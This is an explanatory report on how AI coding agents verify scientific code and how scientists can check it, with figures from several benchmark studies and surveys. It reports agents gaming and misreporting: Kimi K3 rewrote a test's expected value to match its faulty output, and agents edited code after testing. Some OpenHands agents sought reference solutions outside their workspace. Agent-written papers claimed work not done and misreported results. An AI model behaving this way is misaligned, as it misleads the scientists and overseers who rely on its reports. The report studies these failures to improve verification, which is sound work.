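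An agent that keeps revising a program can benefit from starting again after a while. In *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025), all six models did better when they dropped a failing program after a calculated number of repairs and started again. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 73% to 83%.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied the same choice in much longer sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Their 14 problems have no known best answer, and each submission receives a score. To compare progress across problems, they used Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of $d$ points means odds of $10^{d/400}$ to 1 of having the better solution.

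Independent attempts provide an exact yardstick on this scale. Take the best of $n$ attempts and the best of $m$ others by the same model. Each of the $n+m$ attempts is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first group wins with odds of $n$ to $m$. Its lead is therefore

$$d = 400 \log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points. The agents, which included Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, often improved faster than this at first but more slowly later in the session, so starting over would have been a better use of the remaining tokens.

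A few medium-length sessions can work better than one long session or many short ones. On a shape-packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which means a better solution about 82% of the time. They beat ten short sessions by 355 points, or about 89% of the time.

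## Can a model tell whether its own scientific code is correct?

Often it can't. Coding agents nearly always test their programs before submitting them, but they miss many errors, and a program can pass all of an agent's tests and still give wrong results. Q-SAGE used a trusted solver to reject incorrect results. A scientist with a new problem usually has no such solver, so the agent has to rely on its own checks, called self-verification.

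In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well such checks work. They ran ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of general computer tasks. For each run, they recreated the agent's first complete solution, ran the official tests on it, and compared the result with the agent's own conclusion.

The agents checked their first solution in 99.5% of runs. They noticed an error in 61% of the wrong solutions and fixed about half of those errors. About 90% of the correct solutions passed the agents' checks, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

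This low figure partly reflects how many first solutions were wrong. If 30 of 100 first solutions are correct, and the agent's checks pass about 27 of them along with about 27 of the 70 wrong ones, half of the passing solutions are wrong. If 90 of the 100 are correct, the same checks pass 81 correct solutions and about four wrong ones, so 95% of passing solutions are correct. An agent's approval is therefore more reliable on tasks that it usually gets right.

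Agents judge their work much better when a computer can verify the answer. On *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write advanced mathematics in Lean, 2,959 of the agents' 2,969 final reports of success or failure agreed with the grader.

### A benchmark of finite element programs

The finite element method predicts how an object, such as a bridge or a rubber seal, deforms under load. It divides the object into small pieces called elements. Simple formulas relate the movement inside each element to the movement of its nodes, which are points such as its corners. A program combines the equations of all the elements into one large system and solves it for the movement of every node.

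*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 33 introductory tasks of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of them at least once in five attempts and 26 every time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) followed with 17 harder tasks, including ones on metals that deform permanently, rubber-like materials, surfaces that pull apart, and vibrating structures. The 17 tasks cover 11 different calculations, because some tasks repeat a calculation but give the model more or fewer ready-made functions.

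Hamdi and colleagues tested 15 models, with five trials per task. The models first worked without running any code, in two separate tracks:

- In the first track, the model wrote the program. It counted as correct if its output matched the reference implementation's on all the prepared inputs.
- In the second track, the model wrote tests for the program. A test counted as successful if the reference implementation passed it and every one of a set of deliberately faulty programs failed it.

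### Good programmers and good testers

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, but GPT-6 Astra wrote much better tests.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
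| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

The two columns use different scoring rules, so comparing the models' rankings makes more sense than comparing the percentages in a row. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third at writing tests, although it got only just over half of the programs right.

Fable 5.1's failures at writing tests were concentrated in seven of the 17 tasks, which involve bending plates, surfaces that pull apart, and one version of a vibrating structure. Its tests succeeded 7% of the time on average on those seven tasks and 80% of the time on the other ten. For two of the three plate tasks, it wrote a correct program in all five trials but never a successful test. OpenAI's three models scored between 45% and 75% on the plate tests, while no other developer's model exceeded 15%. How models rank at writing tests therefore depends a good deal on which calculations the benchmark includes.

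Conversely, some models wrote successful tests for a task they never solved. The task asked for the shape functions of the Specht triangle, the formulas that describe movement inside this plate element. Only four of the 75 programs were correct, two by Fable 5.1 and two by Gemini 4 Argon. Yet seven models wrote tests that succeeded every time, and five of those models never wrote a correct program. This is likely because shape functions have known properties, such as particular values at the nodes, that a model can check without being able to derive the formulas.

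The instructions for the second track gave the name and purpose of each test, so the models did not have to decide what to test. An agent checking its own program also has to decide that.

### Right once or right every time

A scientist who asks for only one program needs a model that is consistently right. One success is enough if the scientist can ask for several programs and identify the correct one. Hamdi and colleagues therefore report both pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct, and pass³, the chance that all three are.

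They estimate both from the five trials. There are ten ways to choose three trials out of five. If $c$ of the five are correct, the shares of these ten groups with at least one success and with three successes are

$$\text{Pass@3} = 1 - \frac{\binom{5-c}{3}}{\binom{5}{3}}, \qquad \text{Pass}^3 = \frac{\binom{c}{3}}{\binom{5}{3}}$$

Here $\binom{a}{3}$ is the number of ways to choose three things out of $a$, which is zero if $a < 3$. With three correct programs, every group of three contains at least one of them, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten groups has only correct programs, so Pass³ is 10%.

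| Correct trials out of five | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

When Claude Opus 5 could run its code in a simple harness, it averaged 96.5% on Pass@3 and 77.1% on Pass³ across the 17 tasks. It solved 13 tasks in all five trials and each of the other four in one to three trials. A user who received three programs for one of those four tasks would probably have a correct one among them, but would still have to find out which.

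### Gains and losses from running the code

Hamdi and colleagues also ran six of the models as agents in two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which they wrote for the study, lets a model run Python code and submit a program, but gives it no internet access. OpenHands, a general framework for coding agents, also provides a file editor, a web browser and planning tools. The table shows Pass³ in each setting.

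| Model | Without running code | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.9% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.4% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.9% | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.8% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.1% | 53.5% | 27.1% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most from SimpleAgent. On a vibrating-bar task, it went from no correct programs to five out of five. For GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent raised Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6% but left Pass³ almost unchanged, so the model solved more tasks at least some of the time but did not become more consistent.

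Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, the number of correct programs rose in 41 and fell in 12 with SimpleAgent. With OpenHands, it rose in 31 and fell in 18. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. A model with a steady 80% chance of success gets five out of five programs right about 33% of the time and four out of five about 41% of the time, so a drop from five to four is weak evidence of a real decline.

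Larger drops are harder to dismiss. Kimi K3 solved one task in all five attempts without running code, but in none of its OpenHands attempts, because each one used up its limit of two million tokens. In all, 83 of the 510 OpenHands trials ran out of tokens or time, compared with nine in SimpleAgent. GPT-5.6 Luna also went from five correct programs to none on a task about a vibrating structure, although it finished and submitted all five.

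In early runs, some OpenHands agents looked for the reference implementations outside their workspace, so Hamdi and colleagues isolated the agents from those files. The agents kept their internet access, and some downloaded material from the public collection of earlier FEM-Bench tasks, which may have given them another advantage.

### How wrong programs passed the agents' tests

Hamdi and colleagues examined what agents had checked in 249 trials where the agent finished its work and submitted a wrong program. Every agent had done some verification. The researchers identified six kinds of failure, and one trial could involve several.

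| What went wrong with the check | Cases | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| It covered too few situations | 182 | 73.1% |
| It tested only general properties | 175 | 70.3% |
| It shared an error with the program | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent edited the program afterwards without testing it again | 15 | 6.0% |
| It allowed too large an error | 11 | 4.4% |

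The researchers developed these categories partly by reading more than 20 of the cases, but language models assigned the labels. Three models judged each case; they agreed completely on 104, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. The large differences in the table are therefore more trustworthy than the small ones. The table also excludes successful trials, in which agents may have used equally narrow tests but had no error to miss.

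GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were too narrow to catch a failure in a program it wrote for a vibrating three-dimensional structure. It tested the program only on a unit cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The program passed every test but failed on a mesh of distorted elements.

Testing a finite element program on a cube can miss many mistakes. These programs use a small table of numbers, the Jacobian matrix, to relate each element to a standard cube. For an element that lines up with the axes, all the numbers off the diagonal can be zero, so a program that swaps the rows and columns by mistake still gets the right matrix. In a distorted element, the same mistake would change the result.

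GLM-5.2 made the second kind of mistake on the same task. It confirmed that the stiffness matrix, which relates the forces on the nodes to their movement, was symmetric, and that moving the whole object rigidly had the expected effect. It took this as proof that the method was right, but its program also failed on the distorted mesh. A single spring shows why such checks are weak. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the movements of its two ends, the forces on them are

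$$\begin{pmatrix} F_1 \\ F_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} k & -k \\ -k & k \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u_1 \\ u_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

A spring's stiffness matrix is symmetric for any stiffness $k$, and moving both ends by the same amount never produces a force. A program that uses twice the correct $k$ therefore passes both checks but predicts half the correct stretch.

*Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a similar problem in simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. The request was to inject 2 kg per second for 1,460 days and then only monitor the site until day 3,650. The input files a model generated set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop the injection on time. The simulations still passed a mass conservation check, because the stored amount grew by exactly the amount injected. But injecting 10 kg per second until day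 3,650 would put 12.5 times the requested amount underground.

### Tests that repeat the program's error

Some agents made circular checks like those in *FrontierPhysics*. Kimi K3 had to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms permanently. It misinterpreted one of the material's parameters and made the same mistake in both the program and the expected results of its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five official checks.

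On a related task, Kimi K3 started with a correct expected value for the stress. When its program gave a different value, it left the program unchanged and replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched the program's output. Its own test then passed, but three of the five official checks failed. The PRBench agents that submitted clearly wrong output had no such passing test.

Research on everyday software suggests that seeing faulty code makes tests worse. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of 14%. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports a rate of 25% without this influence, so even the independent tests missed most faults.

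The same problem can affect the plan for a whole project. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then used that schedule to check whether it had run everything. The checker reported 41 out of 41 experiments complete.

Replacing the agent's judgment with a strict automatic comparison doesn't solve this if the agent supplies the standard. In another experiment with the MOOSE benchmark, Song and colleagues had models write down their interpretation of a request and then write the input file. Each model then revised the file, either after checking it itself or after receiving a report from a program that had compared the file with the model's written interpretation. The models had reasoning turned off and could revise only once.

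The self-check raised GPT-5.4's score, a weighted share of requirements met, from 81.1% to 81.5%, while the report lowered it to 77.8%. In many of the cases that got worse, the model had misread the method in its written understanding and then changed correct code to match. GPT-6 Sol gained 1.8 points from the self-check and 4.2 from the report. When Song and colleagues corrected the written understanding, the report also became more useful than the self-check for GPT-5.4 and the two other models it had clearly hurt.

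### Late edits and loose tolerances

Some agents wrote adequate tests but then submitted a different program from the one they had tested. After its tests had passed, GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated the permanent deformation of a metal. The new version gave a negative total for a quantity that can only grow. Of the 15 cases of this kind, 14 occurred in the SimpleAgent harness, which required the agent's latest run to finish without crashing but didn't check whether the submitted program was the one that had run. A harness that made this check could prevent the failure without any improvement in the model.

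In another case, GPT-5.6 Luna tested its code with an error tolerance larger than the movement it expected, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. The program it submitted failed all six official checks.

### Finding errors in someone else's code

Newer models can be good at spotting errors in programs they didn't write. *Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) took 32 programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids and made a faulty version of each, for example by reversing a sign. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 93% of the programs correctly just by reading them. Running them as well raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Whenever it correctly called a program faulty, it also identified at least one of the corrupted lines.

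When the older Gemini 2.5 Flash used extended reasoning and correctly called a program faulty, it still missed every real defect 31% of the time. It tended to notice the strange output but blame an unrelated part of the code. Misleading comments also made its judgments less accurate. With reasoning turned off, it accepted only 25% of the valid programs when the researchers inserted comments from a program for a different equation, even after running the programs.

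These results are compatible with the finite element study. Berman and colleagues used textbook-style programs, and many of the defects made the results grow without limit or turn into "not a number". The agents in the finite element study mostly submitted programs whose output looked reasonable to them. A model that judges another model's program is also not committed to an earlier interpretation of its own.

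### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues tried to make the checks more independent by dividing the work between two agents, a coder and a tester. Both received the task description, but neither could see the other's conversation history. The procedure was as follows:

1. The coder writes a program and may run code up to three times before handing over a version.
2. The tester receives a compiled version, which it can run but whose source code it can't read. It writes tests from the task description.
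3. The tester sends the coder written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves.
4. The coder revises the program, and the tester runs all its existing tests again and may add, change or remove some.
5. Only the tester can submit the program, and only when every test passes.

If the tester can't see the source code, it can't copy the coder's reasoning or be misled by a comment. It also can't find mistakes by reading the code, which Gemini 3.7 Flash did well. The tester submits the version it tested, so the coder can't change the code after testing.

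One task concerned a rubber-like material that stretches a lot under load, with Claude Fable 5.1 writing the code and GPT-6 Astra testing it. Fable's first program matched an exact solution for a uniform stretch to within about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$, but when Astra tried other loads and meshes, seven of its 15 tests failed. After Astra's comments, Fable corrected the calculation of how the forces change as the material deforms, and failures dropped to four.

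Astra then moved the entire boundary of the object by the same amount. The inside should have moved with it, but a node in the middle ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative of a shape function. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's accumulated tests and the official evaluation. The test that exposed the last error checked a general property, so such checks are useful, though not sufficient.

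Both pairings did well, but the better one was not the one that the separate tracks would suggest.

| Coder and tester | Correct programs | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone, without running code | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, without running code | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Fable 5.1 as coder, Astra as tester | 88.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| Astra as coder, Fable 5.1 as tester | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |

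Astra wrote much better tests than Fable in the test-writing track, but the pair did better with Fable as the tester. The difference is only four correct programs out of 85, so it may be chance. The tester may also benefit from being able to run and improve its tests, which the models in the test-writing track couldn't do.

Fable wrote 75 correct programs with Astra as its tester, only one more than it wrote alone. Its Pass³ still rose because it succeeded five times out of five on more of the tasks. The testers approved 16 wrong programs in 170 trials. Eight were for the Specht shape functions, and seven were for the plate task in which the coder had to write those functions itself.

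The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the roles. Hamdi and colleagues never ran Fable 5.1 or Astra alone in SimpleAgent, so the pairs had two advantages, a second agent and the ability to run code. A single agent with the same models and budget might have gained nearly as much by testing its program more thoroughly. Hamdi and colleagues recommend such a comparison for future work. Their six kinds of failed check also come entirely from weaker models than the two in these pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash account for 127 of the 249 cases, and Claude Opus 5 accounts for 19.

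## How should scientists check code that a model has written?

Scientists should check the code's output against evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as an exact solution, a calculation by hand or a second program written from the original source. Few reported doing so in 2025. Most ran the code and looked at the result, which catches crashes but can miss silent errors.

### What researchers do now

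*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from a July and August 2025 survey of researchers who program, nearly all of them in the United States. Each respondent described one task for which they had used an AI tool and how they had decided the result was acceptable. The table covers the 506 accounts that were clear enough to classify. An account could mention several checks.

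| How the researcher judged the result | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with an earlier or known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the tool to explain its code | 2.8% |
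| Ran a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Asked a second AI tool | 0.4% |

The true shares are probably higher, because people don't write down everything they did. O'Brien and colleagues also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account mentioned a set of tests. Elsewhere in the survey, 29% of these people said they regularly used unit tests (small automated tests of single functions), but few of them mentioned such tests when explaining why they had accepted a model's code.

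Researchers took more care with some tasks than with others. Of the 88 who had asked for help with debugging, 31 mentioned only running the code as a check. Of the 59 whose task was mathematical or scientific computing, such as turning published equations into a program, only seven did. Some of the others compared the output with textbook examples or worked out a few values by hand.

Programmers with less than about four years of experience trusted the tool more than themselves, while more experienced programmers trusted themselves more. But the more experienced programmers didn't report doing more checks or different ones.

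People who felt sure they could judge the code didn't report more checks. Their certainty was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Short written accounts are a crude measure of checking, so O'Brien and colleagues could have missed a weak correlation. Still, scientists can infer little about how a colleague checked the code from the colleague's assurance that it is fine.

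O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check brings in evidence from outside the scientist's exchange with the tool. A reference implementation, a hand calculation or another person's review does so at least partly. Running the code, looking at its output and asking the same tool for an explanation do not. Most respondents weren't yet using coding agents, which also write and run their own tests. Those tests add no outside evidence either, and they can repeat the program's errors.

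### Errors that got through

The astrophysicist Paul Sutter used an AI tool extensively to rewrite his program for finding voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies. The new version ran ten times faster than the old one and could handle surveys a hundred times larger, but it contained a silent error. Sutter learned of it in February 2026, ten minutes into a talk presenting the program to collaborators, when one of them said that something seemed off. The program handled the edges of the surveys wrongly, and every later result depended on that step (Tangermann, 2026, *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*).

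Such a mistake can easily occur at the edge of a survey. A survey covers only part of the sky, so the data contain no galaxies beyond its edge. A program that searches for voids, or empty regions, needs a rule for telling this gap from a real void. Scientists can test the rule by making an artificial catalogue of galaxies with voids of known size, some in the middle and some close to the edge, and checking whether the program finds them all. A plot of the results for a real survey is much less informative, since nobody knows in advance where the voids should be.

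When an agent writes a whole paper, the paper may also misdescribe what the code does. In *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which an agent's checker overlooked four missing experiments, Lee and colleagues asked nine agents to carry out follow-up studies to 15 published or recent papers. For each paper, a scientist who had worked on it, usually at a US national laboratory, proposed a direction for the follow-up and set conditions that it had to meet. The agents received these conditions, the original paper, its code and its data. They had no time limit and could reopen their work up to five times to improve it.

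None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a further analysis of the same papers, gives two examples of what this check covers: whether the reported values come from recorded output, and whether the code implements the method described.

| Defect | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
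| The paper claims work that the agent didn't do | 68 |
| The agent used data reserved for the final test during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the method it is compared with | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

Typed-in results and mismatches with the paper concern the code, misuse of reserved data concerns how the agent ran its experiments, and the other defects concern the reporting. A program can correctly carry out a different method from the one in the paper, so the 90 mismatches don't mean that 90 programs were wrong. But a reader who has only the paper would draw the wrong conclusion whether the program was wrong or correctly used a different method.

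A single violation was enough for a paper to fail. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. Its own papers did best, with 11 of 15 passing and no mismatches between paper and code. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers and four of Claude Opus 5.5's passed, while no papers from the other six agents did. Astra may have judged its own work leniently, so the comparison between agents is less certain than the overall result.

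Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs. In 58, the agent took a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but didn't fix the problem, and instead reported it or continued with a weaker solution. Scientists who receive such a paper can start by tracing its main numbers back to the logs and comparing its methods section with the code.

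### Using a model as the reviewer

A second model can look for errors in the first one's work, but someone has to check what it finds. In November 2026, a widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of these were the AI's own errors. The audit screened about 50,000 papers, mostly for things like plagiarism and retractions, and the 872 reported errors came from a closer reading of only 659 papers.

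Durrett, a computer scientist, reports that the astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of the claims. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the masses of galaxies relate to their content of heavy elements. Astronomers infer this content from a galaxy's light, and different calibrations give different values. Claude objected that the paper's simulations matched observations only because the comparison mixed calibrations. Torrey thought the word "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. Claude's proposed correction relied heavily on one calibration that specialists generally avoid. Claude seems to have lacked knowledge of the field's conventions, which models also often lack when they write code.

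Torrey looked only at papers he already knew, so Durrett's examples don't show what share of the 872 claims is wrong. A smaller audit in mathematics went better. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes having AI check a few dozen papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and the mistakes in all five were real. One was in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written and long been unsure about. Mathematicians can settle whether a reported mistake is real by going through the proof, but deciding whether a simulation "matches" observations takes some judgment.

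Large audits also produce many false alarms because most of the code they examine is correct. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 functions, of which 20 contain a serious error. It finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly objects to 5% of the other 980, which makes 49 false alarms. Only 18 of its 67 objections, or 27%, are correct. These figures are invented, but they show that a reviewer can find most errors and still be wrong in most of its reports.

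A specific question about a known symptom should produce fewer false alarms than a general one. One respondent in O'Brien and colleagues' study noticed a mistake in a paper they were reviewing, but couldn't realistically find the cause in about 2,000 lines of code. When the respondent described the mistake to ChatGPT, it found the cause immediately.

### Checks that can catch silent errors

A weight on a spring is simple enough to show what different checks can detect. If $x$ is the distance of the weight from its resting position, $m$ its mass and $k$ the stiffness of the spring, then

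$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -\frac{k}{m}\,x$$

Scientists can test a program on a problem whose exact solution is known. For example, a weight of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ oscillates with a period of $2\pi\sqrt{m/k}$, which is 6.28 seconds when $m = k = 1$. A program that uses twice the correct stiffness gives 4.44 seconds, so comparing the two numbers reveals the mistake.

Few research problems have an exact solution, but programmers can often construct one by working backwards. The temperature $u$ in a heated rod, in suitable units, follows the equation

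$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2} + s$$

where $s$ is the heat supplied at each point. Suppose the tester wants the solution to be $u = t^2 \sin x$. The left side is then $2t \sin x$ and the first term on the right is $-t^2 \sin x$, so $s$ has to be $(2t + t^2)\sin x$. The tester gives the program this heat supply, with matching values at the start and at the ends of the rod, and sees whether it returns $t^2 \sin x$. The temperatures needn't make physical sense. This tests whether the program solves the equation correctly, but not whether it is the right equation for the rod.

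Simple limiting cases have exact answers too, but they test only the parts of a program that still matter in the limit. If the strength of the potential in the zirconium calculation is set to zero, the neutrons should pass straight through, but they would do so even if the radius were wrong. Calculating the radius by hand is a better check, provided the scientist compares the result with the value FRESCO actually uses.

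**Conserved quantities.** Without friction, the energy of the weight and spring stays the same. With $m = k = 1$ and velocity $v$, it is $(x^2 + v^2)/2$. The simplest way to simulate the motion is to move forward in steps of length $h$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + hv, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v - hx$$

Squaring and adding the two equations gives

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + v_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 + h^2)(x^2 + v^2)$$

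so the energy grows by a factor of $1 + h^2$ at every step. For $h = 0.1$, it is 2.7 times too large after 100 steps. The program has no bug in the usual sense, but the method is unsuitable for long simulations, and printing the energy makes this obvious. But a good method with twice the correct stiffness would pass this check, just as the carbon dioxide simulations that injected too much gas passed theirs.

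**Convergence.** Many programs divide time or space into small steps, and their results should become more accurate as the steps shrink. For a method of order $p$, the error is roughly proportional to $h^p$. Halving the step therefore divides the error by 2 for a first-order method and by 4 for a second-order one. From the errors in two runs, a tester can calculate

$$p = \log_2 \frac{\text{error with step } h}{\text{error with step } h/2}$$

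The table shows invented errors for three programs that are all supposed to use a second-order method.

| Step | Correct program | Mistake in the method | Wrong stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.240 |
| $h/2$ | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.210 |
| $h/4$ | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.2025 |

When the step size is halved, the correct program's error falls from 0.040 to 0.010, so its order of accuracy is $p = \log_2 4 = 2$. If the error falls only to 0.020, then $p = 1$, and the program probably contains a mistake. For example, leapfrog is a second-order method that stores the velocity half a step later than the position. If a program doesn't move the starting velocity forward by half a step, its result still approaches the right answer as the steps shrink, but only at the first-order rate, and a plot of the motion could still look right.

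A low $p$ can also have harmless causes. Many second-order methods become less accurate near a sudden jump, such as a shock wave. If the steps are too large, the errors don't yet follow a regular pattern, and with extremely small steps, rounding errors dominate. At least three step sizes are therefore worth testing, first on a smooth problem.

With the wrong stiffness, the error levels off near 0.2, but the tester can see this only by comparing the program's output with the exact solution. Without an exact solution, scientists usually compare successive runs. Here, those differ by 0.030 and 0.0075, a ratio of 4, as they do for the correct program. So a convergence test without a known answer can show that the program solves some equation properly, but not that it has the right stiffness or radius.

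A second, independently written program can catch a wrong stiffness or radius if its programmer starts from the original definition. For the zirconium calculation, another person or model would be given Koning and Delaroche's paper, but not the first program or its input file. Two models may still misread a passage in the same way, so agreement between a model and a person is better evidence than agreement between two models.

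**Deliberately broken code.** Scientists can check a set of tests by putting mistakes into a copy of the program, such as a reversed sign, a missing factor of 2 or a radius enlarged by 22%, and seeing whether the tests fail. If the tests still pass, they don't check that part of the calculation properly. Hamdi and colleagues graded models' tests this way.

The share of deliberately broken versions that pass the tests also estimates the share of real mistakes the tests would miss. This estimate may be too low, since deliberate mistakes are often cruder than real ones. It is also uncertain when there are few broken versions. If two of 20 pass, the estimate is 10%, but tests that really miss 25% of such mistakes would let through two or fewer of 20 about 9% of the time.

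### What is a passed test worth?

Suppose that 80 of 100 programs are correct, that all the correct programs pass the model's own tests, and that 60% of the wrong ones pass too. Then 80 correct programs and 12 wrong ones pass, so passing the tests raises the probability that a program is correct only from 80% to $80/92 \approx 87\%$.

If an independent test lets through only 10% of wrong programs, two of the 20 wrong programs pass, and the chance that a passing program is correct rises to $80/82 = 98\%$. Requiring programs to pass the model's own tests as well raises the chance only slightly, to 98.5% at best. That assumes the two sets of tests miss unrelated mistakes, so that an average of 1.2 wrong programs pass both.

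In general, if a share $p$ of programs is correct beforehand and a share $q$ of the wrong ones passes, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

| Share correct beforehand | After passing the model's own tests ($q = 60\%$) | After passing an independent test ($q = 10\%$) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 87% | 98% |
| 50% | 63% | 91% |
| 30% | 42% | 81% |

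If 80% of a model's programs are correct before testing, a scientist can be 99% sure of a program that passes tests which miss 4% of wrong programs. If only 30% are correct, the tests can miss no more than 0.4%. Nobody knows these shares exactly for a new problem. The calculation also assumes that correct programs always pass, which was not true in SciCode, where many tests rejected correct answers.

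### How much checking is enough?

Scientists should check code more carefully the more harm a wrong result could do and the further the task departs from standard use. O'Brien and colleagues note that for a cosmetic change to a plot, looking at the plot may be the right check. When a program cleans or merges data, running without an error is little evidence that it worked correctly, because lost or duplicated rows may not be visible in the result. One of their respondents first ran the code on two small data files made so that the answer was easy to work out.

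| Task | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|
| Changing the colours of a plot | Look at the plot |
| Merging two data files | Try two tiny files with an obvious result, then count the rows in the real one |
| Running established software on a standard problem | Start from a verified input file, calculate the main derived quantities by hand and repeat the run with smaller steps |
| Implementing a new or altered method for publication | Do all of this where it applies, and add exact solutions, deliberately broken code, a second program written from the source and a specialist's review |

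High stakes can justify more checks even for a routine task. For example, if doctors will use the result of a standard regression to choose a treatment, it may be worth writing a second implementation to check the first.

*PLOS Computational Biology* published two guides for scientists in 2026. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, August 2026) covers writing code in environmental science. *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* (Auslander, October 2026) covers the whole path from data to conclusion in computational biology, including the code. Auslander warns that a model's output can directly become an analytical decision or a biological interpretation. The tools also let laboratory biologists and clinicians with little computational training use advanced methods. This combination is risky, given that the less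 experienced programmers in O'Brien and colleagues' survey trusted the tool more than themselves.

Scientists most need to know the subject when the work is new. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026), a physics professor, describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical physics calculation using only text prompts. The resulting paper took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. Schwartz found Claude impressively capable but so sloppy that it took an expert to judge its accuracy.

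Such scrutiny is hard to keep up. One survey respondent admitted that as the work went on and the code grew more complicated, they read it less and just ran it more. Automated tests help because a scientist can write them while the program is still short and run them again after every change.
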